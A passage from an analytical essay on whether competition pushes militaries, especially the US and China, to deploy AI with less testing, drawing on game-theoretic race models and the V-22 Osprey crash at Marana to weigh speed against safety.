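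In October 2026 Hegseth was still looking for rules he could remove without Congress. Primary Ignition's *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in New Reconciliation* (2026) reports that he told officials on a conference panel about autonomous weapons, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away." At the same event Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, said that drone developers would get more access to Army test ranges, where soldiers could try their systems. Both removing rules and giving developers more access to test ranges can speed up a programme, but only the added testing helps find faults.

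The changes give officials more freedom to skip tests and leave fewer people to object, so Premise 4 is plausible for the United States. But the evidence so far doesn't include a documented case of units receiving an AI system before its tests were complete.

### The case for speed

Supporters of faster deployment point out that armed forces normally adopt technology slowly. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argues that the Pentagon has historically deployed too little AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). Scharre worries about haste but agrees that armed forces lag behind companies in information technology. The F-35 fighter took about 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment. If a language model took even three years to reach a headquarters, staff would start with a tool that everyone else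 had already discarded.

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Suppose enemy drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new AI-guided defence would prevent half of those deaths. Six months of extra trials would then mean six more deaths. Suppose also that the untested system may have a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard during those six months, and that the trials would reveal the fault.

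Expected deaths from fielding the system early = 12 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that this happens

Fielding the system early leads to fewer expected deaths than waiting if 12 × *p* is less than 6, which means that *p* is below 50%. A commander who waits for certainty can therefore lose more lives than he saves. But only testing can give him a good estimate of *p*, and without it he might think that *p* is 5% when it is 60%. A short trial that catches the most dangerous faults may be better than either a six-month trial or no trial.

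Delay could also weaken deterrence, because a rival that believes American forces are slow to adopt useful weapons may be more willing to risk a war. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* describes a Pentagon that now treats delay as a strategic risk to readiness and deterrence. People who hold this view think safety matters, but they also think that losing a war, or having to fight one that stronger forces would have prevented, would kill far more people than accidents.

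Supporters also argue that using a system reveals faults that no laboratory would find. This is often true of common faults in systems with many users. If a chatbot makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 questions, and three million staff each ask one question a day, about 300 will see it on the first day. Engineers can correct it within a week, and few of the mistakes will do much harm.

But rare faults are hard to find through use when few people use the system. If a targeting aid misidentifies an ambulance once in 10,000 uses, the chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 uses is about 10% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A unit could use the system successfully for months, conclude that it was safe, and discover the fault only by attacking an ambulance. The argument for learning through use is therefore much stronger for GenAI.mil than for weapons, yet Hegseth's memo applies the same wartime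 approach to both.

### Whether rivals cause the haste

Premise 3 requires that a government speed up deployment because it thinks a rival has advanced. Haste during a competition is not enough to show this. The clearest way to check is to look for documents that give an assessment of a rival as the reason for speeding up.

In CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco and colleagues write that China's rapid procurement "should further motivate U.S. leaders" to reform U.S. procurement, pay for varied research and make quick experiments possible. Their evidence of this speed is that many PLA requests gave suppliers only three to six months.

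The deadlines support the advice only weakly, though it may still be good. They show when units wanted a product, not when they received one, and many of the projects were small trials. Comparing them with the F-35's 25 years would greatly exaggerate the Pentagon's slowness, because the Pentagon also buys small prototypes quickly. A fair comparison would need American purchases of similar size, with delivery dates for both countries. Probasco and colleagues also recommend talks with China on minimum technical standards for decision support systems, so they are not simply calling for haste. Their report was published in February 2026, so it cannot have prompted Hegseth's memo the month before.

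The memo is weak evidence for premise 3. Hegseth mentions "adversaries" but names no rival country and cites no foreign system or advance. He writes that the United States must build on its existing lead. According to the memo, the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Michael likewise promised the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry". Even if Chinese progress in AI stopped, the 30-day deadline would still apply whenever an American company released a model.

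In an assessment published on 23 December 2025, 17 days before the memo, Pentagon officials also judged the AI features on show at the Zhuhai Airshow to be aspirational or modest. Hegseth may have seen more alarming secret reports, but the public record contains no inflated estimate of Chinese military AI that could explain his order.

Members of Congress come closer to citing rivals as the reason. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators justify the bill's spending by citing the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also complain about the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology, but they write that American military operations in 2026 exposed this problem. They don't assess any rival's AI.

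Recent wars seem to explain the rush to buy drones better than Chinese AI does. The Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, said when announcing the budget that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that Michael has pointed to the thousands of cheap systems fighting one another in Ukraine and Iran. The rush is partly a response to rivals, because Russia and Iran use many of those drones. But the evidence behind it comes from weapons that armies have already used in combat. A government could hurry for this reason even if all its assessments of foreign AI were accurate.

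Domestic politics and lobbying also matter. Hegseth justified the budget partly by saying that previous administrations had underinvested while enemies grew stronger. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that President Trump told Republicans in November that they "must deliver for our Warriors" and that Democrats never would. The Stimson Center found broad support in the defence industry for the changes in the 2025 policy bill, and technology companies were asking for changes that they said would get innovations to the armed forces faster. These companies would want easier sales even without a foreign rival, but a rival gives them a more persuasive argument than their own profits. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have used competition with China in this way.

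The drivers are therefore difficult to separate. The same politician may sincerely believe in a Chinese threat, represent a district with a drone factory and have watched footage from Ukraine. Politics can also work against speed. Senior members of the armed services committees have warned against large changes in autonomous warfare without a clear strategy for ethical and operational oversight, and Senate appropriators refused to rely on one-off funding.

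The missile gap is a clearer case of the mechanism in premise 3. In March 1961, after years of warnings that the Soviet Union was ahead, President Kennedy asked Congress to fund building Polaris missile submarines faster and expanding the capacity to make Minuteman missiles. Six months later, American agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet launchers. Domestic politics played a part then as well, since Kennedy had campaigned on the gap.

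The evidence on military AI supports a weaker version of the premise, that a general belief in competition makes haste easier to justify and harder to oppose, because officials don't want to be blamed for letting China win. But the public documents don't show that a particular assessment of Chinese AI, accurate or inflated, made the United States move faster than it would have anyway because of commercial progress and recent wars.

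### The same pattern in China

Some of the same motives appear in Chinese sources. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for technology to counter perceived American strengths, such as tools to detect US ships and submarines and to interfere with satellites. American forces clearly influence what the PLA wants to buy, but it is less clear from these requests whether they also make the PLA buy it sooner.

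The PLA also has domestic reasons to want AI. It hopes decision support systems will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers, and it would presumably want this even if the American armed forces had no AI. Its traditional suppliers have struggled to develop the necessary technology, so it has turned to commercial companies. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, and two months later the unit in Anhui asked for a cyber range compatible with it. McFaul and Bresnick report that another unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The armed forces of both countries seem to respond quickly to new commercial models.

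It is not known whether the PLA cuts testing to move faster. Short deadlines for prototypes don't show whether it does, and Chinese authors' complaints about inadequate testing may describe a shortage of equipment and data rather than a decision to hurry. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, thought that China and Russia were likely to field systems after less rigorous testing than American ones. Nobody outside the PLA can check that forecast without Chinese test records. The commission used it to argue for more rigorous testing, but an official who wanted to field systems quickly could use it to argue that the United States can't accept the delay.

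Chinese analysts face a similar problem when they assess the United States. They can read Hegseth's memo and see that the Pentagon asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much. The Senate's bill would give the group about $3 billion extra. An analyst in Beijing who reported the request as money already spent would greatly overstate the American programme, and could give the PLA a reason to hurry too.

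## What models of races say about information and safety

The public record does not show whether any estimate of Chinese AI led the United States to test its own systems less. Economists and political scientists have used game theory to study the problem, working out what each side would do if it always chose its best response to the other. Their models can show when cutting testing to keep up with a rival would serve a government's interests, and whether better knowledge of the rival would make such cuts more or less likely, but not how often governments make them.

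### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster.

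| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and there is no disaster | 1 |
| A rival wins and there is no disaster | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster, whoever caused it | 0 |

Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. The rival then compares two payoffs:

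- Overtaking: just under *s* − Δ
- Letting the leader win: (1 − *e*) × *s*

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. If its lead is at least as large as *e*, it can be completely safe and still win. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the best team and the second best.

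The rival loses, but its presence still makes the leader less careful. With *e* = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 87.5%.

### When the leader misjudges its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams may lack information but never believe anything false. Open-source assessments can be false, so the table extends the model, purely for illustration, to a leader that misjudges its lead. In this example, *e* is 0.8 and the true lead is 0.4. The leader acts on its own estimate, while the rival knows both the true lead and the leader's choice.

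| Lead the leader thinks it has | Safety it chooses | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.50 | Leader | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | Rival | just under 0.35 | about 65% | about 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | Rival | just under 0.60 | about 40% | about 0.12 |

A leader that overestimates its rival, as in the top row, still wins but gives up half its safety unnecessarily. This illustrates how overestimating a rival can raise the risk of accidents.

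Understating the rival has a less regular effect, because it can raise or lower the risk. A leader that thinks it is 0.6 ahead takes too many precautions, choosing a safety level of 0.75, and the rival overtakes it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35. A smaller mistake is more dangerous. If the leader thinks its lead is 0.44, it chooses 0.55, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.15, and the risk is about 85%. But a leader that thinks it is 0.8 ahead is so careful that the rival can overtake it while staying fairly safe, and the risk falls below the 50% that a correct estimate would have produced.

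The last column suggests why governments might prefer to overstate a rival's strength. The leader's expected payoff is 0.25 if it thinks its lead is 0.2, but only 0.07 if it thinks its lead is 0.6, because it then loses the race. A leader unsure of its lead would therefore do better to risk underestimating it, even though disaster is then more likely (75% rather than 65%). A neutral country that cares only about avoiding disaster would prefer the leader to overestimate its lead.

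These figures depend on the rival being well informed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the rival's choice when both sides know the truth as (1 − *e*) × Δ/*e*, which is 0.1 in this example. Suppose the rival chooses 0.1 because it assumes the leader has judged its lead correctly, but the leader thinks it is 0.6 ahead and chooses 0.75. The rival then unintentionally wins with almost no precautions, and the risk is 90%.

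### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about teams' capabilities tends to increase the average risk. They compared three situations: no team knows anyone's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. They assigned each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

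Their formulas give these average risks for two teams with *e* = 0.8:

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 35% |

Teams are safest when they know neither team's capability, because a team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell when taking less care over safety would help. In the first column, both teams choose *s* = μ ÷ 2*e* = 0.625 whatever their real capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c* ÷ (1 + *e*), so weak teams take the largest risks. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

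"Racing to the Precipice" concludes, in effect, that the danger increases as teams know more, but it acknowledges an exception when μ and enmity are low. The table shows this exception at μ = 1, where teams that know everyone's capability are slightly safer than teams that know only their own. Public knowledge is more dangerous when μ is large. If teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless team wins only when its rival is weak too, and for two teams the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ². If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, and the chance of a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

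These averages are consistent with the earlier example, in which the leader did best by knowing its true lead. An uninformed team in the model knows the range of possible capabilities and allows for it, whereas the mistaken leader was sure of a wrong number. An analyst who reports that she doesn't know how far a rival has got leaves her government in roughly the uninformed team's position, but if she reports a guess as fact, she puts it in the mistaken leader's.

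The number of teams also affects the risk. With μ = 1, *e* = 0.8 and every team's capability public, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 59% to 79%, because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability.

### When disclosure helps

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this assumption and got a different answer about disclosure. In their version the better-performing state is only more likely to win:

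Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *gap*))

The *gap* is the difference between the two states' scores, and *m* is a parameter called decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win. With a gap of 0.1, the leading state wins about 65% of the time if *m* is 6 and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

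Revealing capabilities has two effects, and the decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines which is stronger. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. If they learn they are close, they cut safety to get ahead, but only when a small gain in performance is likely to win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In the case they plot, with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the change comes at *m* = 6.

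They think decisiveness rises as a technology matures and states become surer of what it takes to build it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then spent heavily, and in 1945 it ran the first test even though some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

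The atomic bomb is a good example of how fear of a rival can encourage risk. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the project if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the physicists calculated the danger before the test and found it improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that, as Daniel Ellsberg observed, the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so rivalry with Germany can't explain those risks.

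Their other evidence is also historical rather than experimental. They sort four cases by whether capabilities were public and how large the gap was.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race: high risk | States that stayed within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

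The missile race, which produced the "missile gap" scare, is the most relevant to open-source assessment. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders boasted, hoping the Americans would think they were far behind and give up, but the Americans built faster. If the Soviet government had credibly revealed how few missiles it had, the race might have been less dangerous.

However, the case doesn't fit their model well. States in the model may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range it falls in, so they make no systematic errors. American estimates of the Soviet force were far too high, so the United States was more like the leader in the worked example that underestimated its own lead. The case also shows a government building weapons faster, not skipping tests.

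The space race has a similar limitation. It is good evidence that a visible advance by a rival can speed up a programme, but it doesn't show how much safety was lost. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave priority to an American satellite project that he had allowed to drift. A launch failed in December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958. South Africa is an odd example of a small gap, because it was far behind the two superpowers, the states most opposed to its programme.

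### Leaders, laggards and the option to wait

In the models so far, each team makes a single choice about how safe to be. Real governments can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds this option. In its model, two states learn over time, and at each step either can deploy the technology or wait. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better.

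Whether a close race is dangerous depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is so far behind that taking safety risks would hardly help, it avoids them. Danger then increases if the laggard catches up, because it has a realistic chance of winning. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes risks while it is behind, and danger decreases when it catches up and no longer needs to take them.

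This differs from the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a smaller lead always means less safety, except when the lead is too large to matter. It also makes intelligence harder to use. A report that China is catching up with the United States in military AI could mean that Chinese commanders have either more or less reason to take risks. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how much the commanders mind being behind and what they could achieve by hurrying, and procurement notices contain little information about either.

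Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose a state uses a cautious version of a weapon, with a 5% chance of disaster, because the most powerful version has a 30% chance. Engineers then reduce the 30% to 15%. The state may now decide that the powerful version is worth using, raising its risk from 5% to 15%. If the engineers had reduced the powerful version's risk to 3%, the state could have switched and been safer than before. A short round of testing that removes the worst faults could also increase the total risk if commanders take it as permission to use the system for more dangerous tasks.

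### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

In a long race, information also lets each side check whether the other is holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a steady rate. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes beyond it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk rises or stays the same as the distance beyond the threshold grows.

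The firms either race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold, depending on how dangerous racing is. In the model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and a rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Safety advances at speed *g*, where full speed is 1.

| Danger of racing from the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | They race |
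| Between the two limits | They may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | They hold back |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier.

They then suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. In the middle range, firms hold back because each knows that the other would respond to racing by racing too. A delay weakens this threat, because a firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*) × the delay before its rival notices. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is a year, the lead is six months of full-speed progress, and the firm keeps it even after its rival starts racing. Beyond a certain delay, a firm does better by racing secretly, so firms stop holding back.

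In this model, more information makes both sides safer, the reverse of the main result in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because the firms here can watch each other and respond. In a race where each team chooses once, knowing the rival's strength only helps a team decide how much safety to sacrifice. In a continuing race, that knowledge can also reassure a team that it doesn't need to sacrifice any. But transparency makes a difference only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low enough, firms race even when they can see everything, and if it is high enough, they can hold back without seeing much.

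Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but they think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the delay in open-source assessment would matter a lot, although governments presumably have more recent secret information. Accuracy would matter too. Firms in the model eventually see exactly what their rivals have done, and in the middle range they may respond to any breach by racing permanently. Governments that followed such a rule could start a race over a false alarm, such as a news story reporting that the PLA "uses" a system it had only requested.

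Sharing a discovery goes further than revealing that one has made it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. With his illustrative numbers, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a rule that limited all three. If every company published all its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the rule, because none could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, as Gan acknowledges, and armed forces have even stronger reasons for secrecy.

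A partial exchange may be more realistic. *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly like this, since it offers states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology.

### How well the models fit military AI

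Most of these models assume one decisive prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that some people expect such a prize from artificial general intelligence because the first country to build it might dominate the others. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The paper distinguishes it from "narrow" AI, which is confined to particular tasks and has been the subject of most research on AI and war.

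The systems in the PLA's procurement notices are mostly narrow, and few would decide a war. A better tool for recognising submarines gives one side an advantage until the other improves its submarines or its own tool. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race to build a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter enemies, because coming second does little harm. In the worked example, reducing *e* from 0.8 to 0.3 would let a leader with a lead of 0.4 choose complete safety.

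Sharing the prize also reduces the pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adapts the model of *Racing to the Precipice* to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, to causes that each company values at 60% of its own gain, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in their formula. With a lead of 0.4, the risk then falls from 50% to 20%. This might work for profits, but a state can't easily promise to give away half the gains from a military victory.

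The models also assume a disaster that harms everyone equally, as Bova and colleagues point out. Most military accidents mainly harm the side that had them. A drone that attacks its own soldiers doesn't hurt the enemy, and may help it. A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows what difference this makes. Suppose that an accident costs only the winner, and that the loser gets 1 − *e* whether or not the winner has one. With *e* = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, correctly judged, the results are:

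| Kind of accident | Leader's safety | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Harms everyone and destroys all value | 0.5 | 50% |
| Harms only the winner, and cancels everything it won | 0.6 | 40% |
| Harms only the winner, and costs it less than losing would | 0.4 | 60% |

When an accident would leave the winner with nothing but the rival unharmed, the rival has less reason to overtake, because it gets 0.2 for certain by losing, however careless the leader is. When an accident is less bad than losing, the rival would give up all its precautions to win, and the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. Accidents then become more frequent, but each does less damage. If an accident has a probability of 0.6 and destroys a tenth of the prize, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, compared with 0.5 in the shared disaster.

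This third case is probably closest to how supporters of speed see military AI. If they are right that defeat would do much more harm than accidents, then speed is the better choice in the model for each side taken separately. But the model also implies that both sides could have fewer accidents, without changing who wins, if each trusted the other to keep its precautions.

Another difference is that the loser of a military competition still fields its weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to let both states' precautions affect the shared risk. They find that both states become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When states don't know their capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions affected the risk.

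The assumption that safety always reduces performance is also doubtful for weapons. A targeting aid that mistakes tractors for tanks endangers farmers, but it also wastes ammunition and misses tanks. An army that skipped trials would finish its programme sooner but might end up with a worse weapon. A trade-off between safety and speed is more plausible than one between safety and quality, because even useful tests delay delivery. A government that understood this would cut fewer tests than the models imply, but one that judged its programmes mainly by speed of delivery might cut more.

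The models fit best where one side's accident could draw in the other. Stafford and colleagues give the example of an AI adviser that wrongly concludes an attack is coming and recommends striking first. As in the models, both countries would suffer from the resulting war, and a government that had rushed the adviser into use would have imposed part of the risk on its rival. Even without AI, American and Soviet early-warning systems gave false alarms of this kind several times during the Cold War, but people had time to question them.

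## Whether rushed deployment causes military accidents

The models of races assume that a side that takes fewer precautions has more disasters. The fifth premise of the argument about accidents assumes the same about testing, and past accidents offer some evidence on whether that assumption is right. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, a military transport aircraft. Its managers skipped about two-thirds of one set of planned tests before a crash killed 19 Marines. The V-22 is not an AI system, but auditors and investigators have published far more about it than about any failure of military AI.

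### What counts as an accident

Suppose targeting software labels a group of farmers as fighters, and an officer approves a strike on them after looking at the screen for ten seconds. He didn't intend to strike farmers, so the strike is an accident. The software failed, and the officer probably misused it. An analyst who is only counting accidents doesn't need to decide which mattered more, but someone trying to prevent the next one does, because retraining the officer won't improve the software.

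The case is harder to classify if commanders had already measured the software's error rate at one in ten and used it anyway. Each mistaken strike still fits the definition of an accident, because the commanders did not intend it. But they had accepted that such strikes would happen, and more testing would not have prevented them.

A failure during a trial is an accident only if it does harm. A drone boat stalling in a test is not an accident, for example, unless the stall causes something like a collision. Even then, rushed deployment did not cause the accident, because the boat had not yet been issued to ordinary units. The collision may still be evidence that the programme hurried through an earlier stage of testing.

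Enemies also cause failures on purpose. Suppose one side fits a school bus with a transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar, and the other side's drone attacks the bus. The side that planted the transmitter intended the harm, but the drone's operators did not, so for them it was an accident. Deception is normal in war, so a drone's testing is incomplete if it never includes decoys. Some armed forces might record such an attack as enemy action rather than an accident, so two forces could report different numbers of accidents after identical events.

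### The crash at Marana

The V-22 has a large rotor at each end of its wing. The rotors point upwards for take-off and landing, as on a helicopter, and tilt forwards so that the aircraft can cruise like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace helicopters that dated from the 1960s.

On the night of 8 April 2000, two V-22s approached an airfield at Marana, Arizona, during operational evaluation, in which military crews fly realistic missions to test whether an aircraft is ready for service. According to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, an independent group appointed by the defence secretary, the leading pilot began slowing down without a signal, and the pilot behind him followed 11 seconds later. The second aircraft climbed and then descended at more than 3,900 feet a minute, presumably because its pilot was trying to keep his position. The manual warned pilots not to descend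 faster than 800 feet a minute at low speed. At about 300 feet the pilot lost control, and the aircraft crashed upside down, killing everyone aboard.

The V-22 had most likely entered a "vortex ring state". A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks quickly with little forward speed, air rushes up past the rotor almost as fast as the rotor pushes it down, and the rotor loses lift. Adding power makes this worse. A conventional helicopter in this state usually drops and lands hard. In the V-22, one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it, which rolls the aircraft over. The Pentagon's testing office knew that the V-22 could enter a vortex ring state but had not expected the roll.

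GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter and briefing from Congress's auditors, describes how the programme had reduced its tests. Development flights began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. To recover time and money, managers cut one part of the plan from 103 test conditions to 49, and crews flew only 33 of those. The 16 they missed were all at high weight and at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots. According to GAO, the original 103 conditions tested the aircraft's flying qualities in general, including the vortex ring state, though Scharre describes them as tests of the vortex ring state. The figures therefore don't show how many tests of that hazard the programme dropped.

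According to the review panel, test pilots flew ten test points below 40 knots before the crash, descending at up to 1,700 feet a minute. That was more than twice the manual's limit, and the naval officials in charge decided to stop there. After the crash, test pilots deliberately entered the vortex ring state seven times, at descents of 2,600 to 3,900 feet a minute, so the earlier tests had stopped about 900 feet a minute short of the rates at which it occurred.

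The Navy's operational testers concluded that the crew's manual did not warn pilots properly about fast descents because testing of them was incomplete. The flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control either. Other mistakes were unrelated to the number of tests. Army and Navy pilots use the terms "power settling" and "settling with power" with opposite meanings. The engineer who wrote the warning had trained with the Army, and he put it under the wrong heading, in a section on emergencies.

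Programme officials rejected the criticism, telling Lewis, a reporter for *Flight International*, that the original plan had allowed for every contingency and that they had changed it as data came in, as any programme would. One source said they had found nothing to suggest that the V-22 was more susceptible to the vortex ring state than other aircraft. The review panel partly agreed, since in theory the V-22 has to sink faster than a comparable helicopter before it enters that state. But it also picks up a high rate of descent more easily. In a simulator it went from level flight to a descent of 3,000 feet a minute within three seconds. It also seemed to give less warning than most helicopters. The officials' defence concerned how easily the V-22 entered the state, but much of the danger came afterwards, when the aircraft rolled.

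The official account of the cause has changed. The military investigation of 2000 named the aircraft's rapid descent at low forward speed as the primary cause and poor coordination by the leading crew as a contributing factor, and the Marine Corps publicly blamed human error. In 2016 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, wrote that it was impossible to identify a single "fatal factor", as Fox News reported. *Pilots Officially Cleared of Responsibility in V-22 Crash*, by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes Work as also writing that deficiencies in the development, engineering and safety programmes "likely contributed to the accident". According to CBS News, a review found no fault with the aircraft but concluded that the pilots had lacked adequate training and warnings.

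The evidence shows that managers cut tests to save time and money, and that the crew had inadequate warning of a hazard that engineers had not fully explored. The full test plan would probably have prevented the crash. GAO thought the deleted tests would have provided "considerable knowledge" of the conditions in which the V-22 might lose control. But its briefing does not give the rates of descent in the original plan, so the deleted flights might not have reached 2,600 feet a minute either.

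### What fewer tests cost in knowledge

A simple calculation shows how much confidence a programme can lose by testing less. Suppose that every trial is independent and has the same chance of failure, *p*. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

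| Trials, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% bound) | Chance of missing a fault that appears in 5% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 8.7% | 18% |
| 49 | 5.9% | 8% |
| 103 | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically none |

After 33 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. After 103, it could be no more than about 3%. As the last column shows, a fault that appears in one trial out of twenty would go undetected in 33 trials almost a fifth of the time, but hardly ever in 103.

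This calculation fits real flight tests only loosely, because test pilots don't repeat the same flight 103 times. Engineers choose each combination of speed, weight and rate of descent to learn something different, so 33 flights may amount to one trial each of 33 conditions. The vortex ring state also has a threshold, so a thousand flights at 1,700 feet a minute would have produced no failures and a very low upper bound, and the aircraft would still have rolled over at 2,600. However, engineers can use aerodynamics to predict from one flight what will happen in similar conditions, so a few well-chosen flights can provide more evidence than the table indicates.

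AI systems have a similar problem with thresholds, but engineers have less theory to help them. They have no equation for how much snow the software can tolerate if it has only recognised tanks in desert photographs. A development programme that cuts its tests by two-thirds may lose little information if it drops repeated tests, but it may lose all the evidence it would have gathered on winter performance if it drops the winter trials.

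### Funding deadlines and foreign rivals

Nobody was racing the United States to build a tiltrotor in the late 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991, and the review panel thought confrontations among major powers had become somewhat less likely. The greater threat to the V-22 programme came from within the US government. A month after the aircraft's first flight in 1989, the defence secretary decided it was unaffordable and requested no more funding, and the programme survived only because Congress kept paying for it.

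In a 2005 magazine article quoted by Scharre, the V-22's programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline "was more important" than doing every possible test. The panel attributes some of the pressure to the programme's lack of a reserve for unexpected problems and to the wait for extra money, which could take two years. When flights fell behind, managers had to find the time or money within the existing plan. They also asked for 21 waivers from the requirements for operational evaluation, 11 of them because of serious deficiencies that earlier tests had revealed.

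Managers also had a financial reason to avoid tests, separate from any time pressure. The panel wrote that Pentagon testing had become "largely a report card for possible program cutbacks or cancellations". GAO found that a programme could lose its funding if it failed a test, which gave managers an incentive to postpone the difficult ones. A manager who fears cancellation may skip a test because of what it might reveal, even with years to spare, whereas a government in a race skips it because it takes too long.

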